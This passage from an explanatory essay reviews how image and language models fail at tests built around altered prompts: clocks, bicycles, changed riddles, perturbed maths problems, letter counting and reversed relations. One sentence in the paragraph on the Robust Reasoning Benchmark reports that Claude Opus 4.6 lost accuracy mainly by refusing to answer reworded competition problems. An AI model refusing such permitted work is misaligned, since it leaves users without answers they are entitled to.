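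The four remaining failures are odd ones, because only one is plainly a failure to follow the prompt. Davis asked for an airplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, and got both kinds. The other three were mostly about how objects work:

- For a bicycle with no wheels, the first picture still had a front wheel. After the last attempt, Davis complained only about the chain, and remarked that the AI apparently had "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic".
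- For a white bike with orange pedals, the problem was that the second pedal never became visible.
- For a coffee cup with many holes, ChatGPT drew a full cup that would have emptied itself at once. The prompt had not asked for any coffee, as Davis had noted of the same prompt in 2024.

He then added an eighteenth prompt, asking for a bicycle, seen from any angle, with both pedals visible. The model failed this one too. Its first picture showed pedals that nobody could have turned, and after he objected, the next showed only one pedal. As of May 2026, Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no newer rerun of the set.

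### Bicycles drawn by people

Marcus continued with bicycles in a 2026 post, *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, whose title quotes the headline of Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026), an April review of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Someone had sent him a labelled bicycle picture from the new model, apparently believing that it met his old challenge. He agreed that it looked impressive, but found a brake labelled as the seat stay (part of the frame), a large gear labelled as the rear brake, and a spoke label that pointed at nothing. Since the web has hundreds of labelled bicycles to learn from, he then asked for something rarer, a taller than average tandem with a rack and panniers. That picture had a handlebar shaped like a saddle and a "rear brake" that was part of the luggage rack.

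Marcus conceded that the average human couldn't complete this task either, and there is good evidence for that even with an ordinary bicycle. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to fill in the frame, pedals and chain. She counted only errors that would seriously impair a real bicycle. Of 81 cycling non-experts, 44 per cent made at least one. She told another group beforehand that she was interested in their understanding of how bicycles work, not their drawing skill, and 60 per cent still made an error. Many people drew the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Multiple-choice questions gave similar results, so poor drawing was not the main reason for the errors.

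In Lawson's study, nearly all the people who seldom or never cycled had learned to ride, yet many of them could not say where the chain goes. A picture of a bicycle with an impossible chain is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks something ordinary people have.

But the people and the models failed at slightly different tasks. Lawson's volunteers drew from memory, and when she let another group look at a real bicycle, only 16 per cent made a drawing error. Among cycling experts the figure was 9 per cent. An image model has been trained on far more pictures of bicycles than most people will ever study, so the expert may be the fairer comparison. The volunteers also understood the request. Somebody who draws the chain in the wrong place will still understand "a bicycle with no wheels", so Lawson's results do not excuse a model that includes a wheel when given that prompt.

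### Clocks at ten past ten

A clock showing 6:50 is an ordinary sight in life but rare in photographs, because advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades. Image models also tend to draw 10:10. When Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, it got the time wrong, and he called its grasp of any time but 10:10 "dreadful".

By late 2026 there were proper measurements. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. For the 20 current models he also specified the times, 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in several ways. He kept the first picture that each request returned, so he could not choose the interesting ones. Two AI models read the hands without knowing the requested times, and a third model or Cazzaniga himself settled disagreements. The minute hand could be up to five minutes off. For the current models, the main results were:

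| What the prompt contained | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| Positions in words, plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Results varied widely between models. Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst, got all three clocks right in every picture when the prompt gave the times. Both belong to the generation that OpenAI released in September, according to Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026). Google's Nano Banana 2.1 got seven pictures out of nine right with digits in the main study, while eleven of the 20 models got none right. Flux.2 Max set every clock to 10:10 whether or not the prompt mentioned a time. "AI can't draw clocks" was therefore false as a general claim by October 2026, though it was still a fair description of many products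 on sale.

Better wording had fixed the picture of the horse and the astronaut, but it had no measurable effect on the clocks. A diagram of the dials helped a great deal. With one, Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine, so it could evidently draw hands at those angles. In six pictures from an earlier pilot, the model printed the requested time on the clock face, for instance in place of the date, but still drew the hands at ten past ten. Cazzaniga suggests that the models strongly default to the usual position of the hands and only weakly connect a description to the geometry, though he says his experiment can't identify the mechanism. Some models also copied the diagram's flat look, and a plainer dial may be easier to draw.

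In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tried to repair that connection directly. They tested four older open models, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Flux.1, and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position. Six degrees is one minute for the minute hand, so this test is much stricter than Cazzaniga's. They then converted the angle θ of each hand into the pair (sin θ, cos θ), which keeps 11:59 close to 12:00, and trained a small network to turn these numbers into extra tokens for the prompt. After they also trained the drawing network somewhat further, Stable Diffusion 2.1 placed both hands correctly in 63 to 78 per cent of pictures, depending on who or what read the clocks.

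This fixes the problem, but only for one kind of request. The team had to tell the model which angles matter and train it on clocks with known hand positions. They trained a separate version for circular fractions, such as part of a pizza.

### A full glass and a missing leg

Image models also used to leave space at the top of a wine glass however firmly people asked for a full one, presumably because few photographs show one filled to the brim. In spring 2025, Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* reported that GPT-4o could draw a full glass. On OpenAI's forum, a user proposed closing the thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT: Draw a Full Glass of Wine?* as resolved.

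The wine glass problem wasn't resolved everywhere. In *Follow Up*, a post on the community site Skool, a user of Google's Nano Banana 2 described asking for a full glass of wine and getting one with room left at the top. The user admitted that most restaurants would call it full. "Full" is ambiguous in a way that the time 6:50 is not, so a picture of a normal serving is arguably a sensible answer. Only a prompt that mentions the brim tests whether the model can draw a glass fuller than usual.

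A commentator at Liverpool Hope University took GPT-4o's picture of a full glass as evidence that the model understood abstract concepts such as fullness, and saw a shift towards "something resembling actual reasoning". One picture is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI could have produced the same result by adding some photographs of brimming glasses to the training data. A better test would be whether the model could also draw a full bathtub, a full thimble and a full hat.

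Nobody disputes what the request for a spider with a missing leg meant. Keleher wanted the image for a mock-up of a novel's cover, but in *Draw a Silhouette of a Spider Missing its Front Left Leg* (2025), Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and a Flux model all drew spiders with eight or nine legs. Keleher kept repeating the test and reported some progress a year later in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* (2026). OpenAI's new model removed a leg, but it was the wrong one. Attempts to correct this produced a spider with five legs and a small piece of the unwanted leg floating in space.

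Someone who knew the tools much better then got the right spider after a few attempts. Keleher added this to the post as an update. It didn't contradict the original complaint, which was about the results an ordinary user gets. The helper runs a site of difficult prompts called GenAI Image Showdown, which Willison (2025) credits to Shaun Pedicini. One of its prompts is for a nine-pointed star, which Keleher cites as another shape that is hard for models because it departs from what they have learned.

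Four years on, this is Marcus's distinction between coaxing and understanding again, and it matters in practice. A designer who needs one cover can easily have an expert make a few attempts, but a program that generates thousands of diagrams with nobody checking them has to rely on the first attempt at each.

### What a chosen picture can establish

One clear failure refutes the claim that a model always follows its prompts, but it doesn't show how often the model fails, because readers don't see the prompts that worked. If a model gets 95 per cent of prompts right, someone who tries 45 of them has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure to post. Someone who tries 45 prompts on a model that gets 95 per cent wrong has the same chance of finding at least one success, and that post would look equally convincing.

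A critic can also keep raising the difficulty. In 2022 Marcus needed only a five-word prompt, published by Google, to show a failure. By 2026 he was checking the brake labels in a picture of a tandem, and admitted that most people would fail too. The change suggests that easy failures had become harder to find in the best models, but it is only rough evidence, because nobody records how long they searched or how many correct pictures they discarded.

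Rerunning an old prompt allows a fair comparison between models, but a company may have trained on it. Using new prompts, such as Marcus's prompts about cherries, a monkey and a tandem, avoids that problem, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a failure doesn't show whether models have improved.

Clock tests largely avoid this problem, because a clock face can show 720 different times, counting by the minute, and a tester can pick new ones at random without making the task much harder. To do the same with a horse and an astronaut, a tester has to build a set of scenes that differ only in who does what to whom.

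## Odd questions and altered riddles put to text models

Changing one detail is easier in a written question than in a picture, and the answer is easier to mark. Critics were trying odd questions on language models while image generators were still crude. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of them in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It could only continue a text, so Marcus gave it the beginning of a sentence and looked at what it wrote next.

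When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt described one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". GPT-2 did better when a familiar association was enough. It answered that somebody who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek, but that somebody who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.

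Marcus treated these errors as evidence on the old philosophical question of how much a mind can learn from experience alone. GPT-2 had very little built-in knowledge and was trained on a huge amount of data, yet it couldn't keep track of three trophies. He concluded that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

### What newer models did with the questions

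In June 2022 Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It counted three trophies and four cookies, and answered five to seven of the prompts correctly, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar version of each prompt to check whether OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's exact words, and saw no sign that it had.

Some of the remaining errors were debatable. GPT-3, like GPT-2, completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", although most people in New Jersey speak English. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English. When he asked about the first language of someone from Trenton, the model gave English. A model that continues text predicts what a person would write, which isn't always the correct answer to a test question.

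Alexander then took six failures from a second list, which Marcus and Davis had published in August 2020, and scored the newer GPT-3 at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran nearly the whole list. By their strict marking, the success rate rose only from 45 per cent of 157 tests to 50 per cent of 80, a difference small enough to be chance. They pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts that the old model failed, so he could detect only improvement. GPT-3 did get worse on some prompts. For example, when six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

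In 2023 a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's essay correctly. Some commenters suspected that the questions were already in its training data. Another commenter, who was less suspicious, reworded a couple of the questions and got equally good answers, but that was too few to be a proper test.

### The 2022 argument about world models

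Marcus had replied to Alexander within a day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that the chance of a correct answer had risen from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but said that the general failure had to replicate, not the specific strings that he and Davis had typed. If a model can't keep track of objects, a critic should be able to write new questions about objects and get new failures, even if the model now answers the old ones correctly. Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" by that standard. He thought the systems still had no model of the world, and he expected to make GPT-4 fail too, perhaps with three paragraphs instead of one.

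Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that people may not have such a tidy model either. He described human world models as "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to formal logic when they work well. He had asked a five-year-old the same questions, and she got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. He argued that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain, so poor answers can come from a weaker version of the same process. He also cited the psychologist Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears were there. The peasant said he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

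The evidence from the child is thin, because only one child was tested, on about 15 questions, and she beat GPT-3 by roughly a question and a half. Luria's peasant declined to guess, which may not have been a mistake and was in any case different from GPT-2 inventing 24 cookies. But Alexander needed to show only that a small model's failures don't rule out success by a bigger one, and his argument about size was enough for that. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did better, and nobody knew where the improvement would stop. He gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, a standard that might mean beating a ten-year-old.

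Marcus's standard is the better one for judging generalisation, but, as with pictures, it is hard to apply when nobody counts how many attempts the critic made. A commenter on LessWrong suggested settling the question with a benchmark. If whole classes of problem really stay hard, somebody should be able to build one that models keep failing.

### Riddles without the trick

The closest textual counterpart of a horse riding an astronaut is a famous riddle with a few words changed so that the usual answer is wrong. In the original version of one riddle, you are trapped in a room with three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten for three years. The third door is safest, because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion hasn't eaten for only three days, so the lion is still alive and the first door is safest.

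A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step of its answer. If its training data contained many copies of the original riddle, the doors, the assassin and the lion all make "the third door" a likely answer. Only the empty room and the word "days" count against it. A model that gives these two details too little weight will choose the lion's door and may well explain that the lion starved long ago, which is true only in the original riddle.

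For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of this kind, including the one with the doors. They gave every riddle ten times to each of nine models, and had 100 people each answer three original and three altered riddles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, the average of all nine, and the people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
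|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

People often missed the trick in a question. The models tended to read tricks into plain questions, and these inventive readings caused about 91 per cent of their errors on altered riddles.

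Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models remembered the original riddles by giving them the first 40 per cent of each and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Across models and riddles, for each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 43 per cent higher on the original and 24 per cent lower on the altered version.

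This is better evidence of a bias towards familiar answers than any single wrong answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got most of the altered ones right, so not all language models have this weakness.

The test conditions also made the task harder for the models. None used a thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some altered riddles are also peculiar. The answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", and a reader might reasonably suspect a joke or a typing error. However, people did well on the same riddles.

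Thinking before answering seems to help models with altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7 per cent of the variants, and GPT-4o, which has no separate thinking stage, solved 29.5 per cent. There were 48 variants that only o3 solved and three that only GPT-4o solved. The two models may differ in other ways, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. Even o3 failed on about two in five variants, although the models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles.

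A few of those failures may be due to flawed puzzles. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat rules that out. In a later multiple-choice version, the model has to choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

### Changed names, numbers and premises

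The right answer to a school maths problem is rarely in dispute, because it is a single number. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from the popular test GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 ways. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions, perhaps because some originals had got into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o did almost as well on the new versions as on the originals.

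In a further test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but made no difference to the answer. A problem about counting apples might mention that some were small. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

Part of their evidence was weaker than it looked. They stressed how much a model's score varied across the 50 versions of the test, with one model's best and worst scores more than 12 points apart. But a model with a fixed 85 per cent chance of solving any problem would show a gap of about 16 points by luck alone over 50 tests of 100 problems each. The irrelevant clause lowered scores by far more than luck can explain.

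By 2026 this kind of distraction had become less of a problem for some models. For *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), Golsefid made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within about three points of their normal scores when Golsefid reworded the problems or added irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did much worse with the extra sentences. The added text differed from that in GSM-Symbolic, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

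Some of Golsefid's problems had no answer, and the right response was to point this out. The models flagged 92 to 95 per cent of the problems with missing information. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four models flagged it only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise just did the arithmetic. The smallest model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, flagged it 47 per cent of the time.

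Critics had noticed this weakness years earlier. Davis and Marcus gave GPT-3 a prompt about a photograph of several artists, including Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. No such photograph could exist, but GPT-3 dated it to 1928 or later. Davis also asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months.

Golsefid's result probably has causes besides the models failing to notice that the problems were impossible. The prompt asked for a final number, which discourages objections, though the models still objected when information was missing. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, also marked the answers to the impossible problems, and nobody checked a sample of its marks by hand. All four models were well behind the leading ones by August 2026, so these figures can't show how often the best models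 now accept an impossible premise.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of change to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, making the text harder to read but keeping the problems the same. Two models with downloadable weights, Nemotron-7B and a Qwen3 model, lost 53 and 47 per cent of their accuracy on average, while most closed models held up well. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and lost 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer, which the score does not distinguish from answering wrongly.

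### The letters in "strawberry"

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. Part of the reason is that they don't receive words as letters. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which gives common sequences of letters their own tokens. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each piece. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's. The model has to learn this from other text, such as spelling lists, and then add up the r's across the pieces.

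*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives this explanation and reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's when tested on 7,790 words. *CharBench* (2025) compared several possible causes of error and found that accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser had cut the word. This suggests that counting is difficult for the models, apart from any effect of tokenisation.

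*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that models got the strawberry question wrong until recently. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now get it right, but that small variations could still cause errors in November 2025. Gemini failed, for example, when the question misspelled the word with an extra r and added a distracting remark in brackets. The examples are screenshots from a few deliberate attempts, so they give no error rate. They still show why a correct answer to the famous question is weak evidence that a model can count letters. The evidence is weaker still because the paper also presents signs that developers trained recent models on the question.

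Reasoning helps here too, because a model can spell the word out one letter at a time before counting. In February 2025 Marcus published a new set of errors by the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Among other things, he had asked it to count the vowels in the name of each Canadian province. A week later, the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made none of these errors and had correctly counted the vowels in the names of the US states.

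### ARC-AGI-2

During the 2025 dispute over the bet, Marcus also pointed to weak scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test with no words to misread. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square correct. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers helps little. Leading models were scoring below 20 per cent in July 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent by February 2026, so the earlier scores are no longer evidence of what the best models can't do.

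### Marking answers and comparing pairs

When the answer to a question is a number, such as seven frogs, testers can mark it without a panel of raters. Surge's panel, by contrast, split evenly over the llama's bell. Because the marking is easy and exact, testers can use thousands of questions instead of five.

Testers can also compare a model's answers to the original and altered versions of each question. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this with 677 pairs of maths problems, in which only the names or the format of the numbers differ, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". If q is the original, q′ the altered version, a* the correct answer to both, and f(q) the model's answer, the pair counts as a "flip" when

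f(q) = a* and f(q′) ≠ a*.

Flips can reveal a weakness that the overall score does not show. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right and 90 of the 100 altered versions. Its score is unchanged, but it may have failed eight questions it had previously got right and answered eight others it had previously got wrong. Since the alterations should not have mattered, those 16 flips would show that the model's answers depended on something irrelevant or on luck.

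Comparing two models question by question is useful for the same reason. In PHANTOM RECALL, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 87 of the 149 variants and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 72. Pro's lead was inconsistent across puzzles, since it solved 33 that Flash missed and Flash solved 18 that Pro missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in twenty.

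People can still disagree about how to mark text answers. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, then found that some riddles had other logical solutions. In one, a cowboy rides in on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. His horse may be called Sunday, or he may have arrived just after midnight. Accepting such answers raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent. Under either marking scheme, the models did better on the originals and people did better on the altered versions.

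## Controlled experiments on word order, relations and impossible scenes

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the prompts in advance, change one thing between two versions of each prompt, and count every result, including the successes that a collection of hand-picked failures leaves out. They can test image models this way as well as text models, though someone has to look at every image.

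### What a reversed prompt can prove

The prompts "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" use the same words in a different order, like the two about the horse and the astronaut. A model's success rates on each can show whether it uses word order at all.

If the model ignores the order, it draws from the same range of pictures for both prompts. Let p be the share of those pictures in which the cat chases the mouse, and r the share in which the mouse chases the cat. No picture counts as both, so

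p + r ≤ 1.

If a model ignores word order, its scores on the two prompts can't add up to more than 100 per cent, except by chance. A total of 170 per cent would be strong evidence that the model uses word order, but a total of 100 per cent or less would be inconclusive, because a model might interpret the order correctly and still draw chases badly.

Reversal changes more than the word order. A mouse chasing a cat is a rarer scene than a cat chasing a mouse, and it may also be harder to draw, since the mouse has to look as if it is chasing the cat and not just standing behind it. A lower score could come from the scene's rarity or from the difficulty of drawing it.

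### Basic relations and grammar in DALL-E 2

*Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) reported the first large experiment of this kind. It tested 15 relations that psychologists regard as basic. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as pushing, kicking and helping. Each relation had five prompts, made with random pairs from a list of 12 things, including a teacup, a knife, a robot and an iguana. The prompts did not include reversed pairs. DALL-E 2 produced 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all, and 169 people selected the images that matched their prompts.

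On average, people accepted 22.2 per cent of the images. The figure was 28.4 per cent for prompts with an agent and 16.9 per cent for purely physical ones. No relation scored significantly above 50 per cent. Acceptance also varied widely within a relation. People accepted 87 per cent of the images generated for a child touching a bowl, but only 11 per cent for a monkey touching an iguana.

Conwell and Ullman argued that a system that understood "touching" would apply it to any two things, so DALL-E 2's successes probably came from training on many images of children with bowls. That reading is reasonable, but the model may also have been worse at drawing iguanas. Random pairing kept the researchers from picking prompts they expected the model to fail, but it also produced odd requests, such as a box on a knife, with no ordinary version for comparison. The 22.2 per cent figure therefore mixes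 trouble with relations and trouble with strange combinations.

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena, writing five items for each. They published a mark for every item and the reason for it. Averaging their marks gives the following results.

| Phenomenon | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passives | The plate was broken by the woman | 5% |
| Coordination | The boy wears a red hat and the girl wears a blue tie | 20% |
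| Negation | A tall woman without a handbag | 25% |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | The man drinks water and the woman orange juice | 25% |
| Word order | The mother combs the boy / The boy combs the mother | 33% |
| Pronouns | The woman paints a portrait of her/herself | 40% |
| Comparatives | The bowl has more cucumbers than strawberries | 45% |
| Ambiguity | The man saw the lion with the binoculars | 50% |

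Some of the marking was severe. The prompt about the broken plate scored zero because no picture showed a woman, but a photographer given that sentence might well show only the pieces. Leivada and colleagues also compared DALL-E 2 with young children, who master most of these constructions between about two and seven. But the children had shown only that they could use or understand such sentences, which is easier than painting them.

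Three of the word-order items swap who does what. DALL-E 2 drew a man watering a plant correctly in four images out of four, a mother combing a boy in three, and a dog chasing a man in one. It got none of the reversed scenes right. The two success rates in each pair add up to no more than 100 per cent, so a model that ignored word order could have produced these results, but three pairs are too few to establish that DALL-E 2 ignored it.

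### Reversed scenes in DALL-E 3

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated Conwell and Ullman's test on DALL-E 3, after rewording 25 of the prompts to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. A language model often expanded prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, so the researchers resubmitted each request until the prompt DALL-E 3 received was identical to their own. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement between picture and prompt rose from below 40 per cent to above 80.

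The team then took 30 prompts and reversed them, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly, but only for some relations. The drops were large for "in", "on" and "chasing", but agreement hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where reversal doesn't change the meaning, since a box near a bowl is also a bowl near a box. These last two relations act as a control, indicating that swapping two nouns does no harm by itself, so the large drops must have come from the new scenes that the swaps described.

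The next step was to measure how far rarity explained the results. Fu and colleagues had GPT-3 estimate how likely each sentence was, using the sum

LL = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where wᵢ is the i-th token. Likelier sentences did get better pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, which means that likelihood accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The measure is partly to blame. Every extra token lowers the sum, so a long sentence about an ordinary scene can look less likely than a short one about a strange scene. And a sentence can be rare in writing although the scene is common in photographs.

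DALL-E 3 also struggled when a prompt contained two relations, as in "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Across 60 such prompts, most combinations of relations got low agreement, but a few did well, including one object in another, which was in a third.

The study compared people with models only on seeing, so it doesn't show how well people would draw these scenes. People and five multimodal models, which can take pictures as input, looked at groups of abstract shapes and had to work out the rule that separated the groups. People did better than every model. When a rule involved six objects, four of the models, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance; the exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' basic difficulty was keeping many objects distinct, more than handling relations. These models are now old, so the size of their gap with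 people is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Image models can get a reversed scene wrong even when it isn't absurd. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), DALL-E 3 drew a dog chasing a cat correctly 21 times out of 30, but did far worse with a cat chasing a dog, a scene most people have probably seen. In the failures, the animals either swapped roles or ignored each other.

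Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer a more specific explanation. Their ten actions include a horse riding an astronaut and a mouse chasing a cat. They noticed that models that failed to draw a mouse chasing a cat could draw a mouse chasing a boy. That scene is also very rare in pictures, but so is a boy chasing a mouse. They therefore attribute the failures to the large number of pictures of the opposite scene, as well as the lack of pictures of the requested one.

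Their scores for DALL-E 3, from an automatic measure of how well a picture fits a sentence called VQAScore, show how strongly it favoured the ordinary scene. Over the ten actions, pictures made from the ordinary prompts scored 88.3 against the ordinary sentence. Pictures made from the reversed prompts scored nearly as high against the ordinary sentence, at 84.9, but only 68.9 against the reversed sentence they were meant to show. Reversing the prompt did have some effect, because the ordinary pictures scored even lower against the reversed sentence, at 60.6. However, VQAScore may tend to give a high score to "a cat chasing a mouse" whenever both animals are in the picture, which would make DALL-E 3 look worse than it was. The evidence about the boy is also thinner than the theory requires, since it consists mainly of sample pictures.

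### Scenes under altered laws of nature

A horse on an astronaut's back is strange but breaks no scientific law that matters to the picture. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents CF-World, a benchmark made up largely of counterfactual prompts, which ask for scenes that contradict a known fact or law of nature. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food from the farmer every day until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving.

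CF-World has 1,092 scenarios, each at three levels. A made-up example with ice shows how they differ:

- **Ordinary scene:** a glass of water with ice cubes in it.
- **Altered law, result stated:** in a world where ice is denser than water, a glass of water with ice cubes lying on the bottom.
- **Altered law, result left to infer:** in a world where ice is denser than water, a glass of water with ice cubes in it.

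Google's Gemini-3-Pro drafted the scenarios from school-level principles in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 drafts and kept those that at least two of them approved. To mark the pictures, they used judge models, AI models that decide whether a picture satisfies its prompt. The judge answers several questions about each picture with scores sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the picture's score is their weighted average:

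B = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

The question about the main visible feature, such as where the ice is, has between half and two thirds of the weight. The other questions cover image quality and whether the rest of the scene fits the rule. Pictures can earn partial credit, so an average of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30 per cent of them were right.

These are the results for six of the 14 models, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge. The first four have freely downloadable weights.

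| Model | Ordinary scene | Altered law, result stated | Altered law, result inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Every model did worse once the law changed, but by very different amounts. SANA lost more than half its score even when the prompt described the result. Google's Nano Banana Pro kept about four fifths of its score with the same kind of prompt, and still reached 0.67 when it had to work out the result itself. SANA's difficulty is clearly not a limit on image models in general.

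Lei and colleagues suggest that learning the ordinary world too well can make a model perform worse on altered scenes. Their example is Qwen-Image, which one judge scored above FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes but below it on altered ones. The results as a whole count against this suggestion, because the four closed models scored highest at all three levels.

BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons in words before drawing, scored 0.11 higher than plain BAGEL when the model had to infer the result and 0.13 higher when the prompt stated it. So reasoning seems to have helped with more than inferring the result, perhaps by turning an awkward request into a clearer description.

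### How much of the drop is due to improbability

Models score lower on the altered scenes than on the ordinary ones, but several features of the test make it hard to tell whether this is because the altered scenes are improbable.

One scoring rule in CF-World sets a model's scores for both altered versions to zero if it scores below 0.5 on the ordinary scene, whatever the altered pictures look like. The aim is sensible, since we can't test a model on floating if it can't draw a glass of ice water. But the rule can only lower the altered scores, and it lowers them most for weak models. Each failed ordinary scene scores less than 0.5 out of 1, so Nano Banana Pro's average of 0.93 means that at most about 15 per cent of its ordinary scenes failed. With SANA's average of 0.75, up to about half could have failed. Dropping the failed scenarios from all three averages would have been fairer.

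The judges' instructions also differed between levels. The researchers told Qwen3-VL, the second judge, to be "objective and balanced" on ordinary scenes, but to look for flaws and mark harshly on altered ones, because it had been giving high scores to pictures that still looked normal. The harsher instructions may well have made its marks more accurate, but some of the drop in its scores could come from the change in tone. Gemini's instructions changed less. The researchers warned it that models often draw normal objects, but also told it to forgive small defects.

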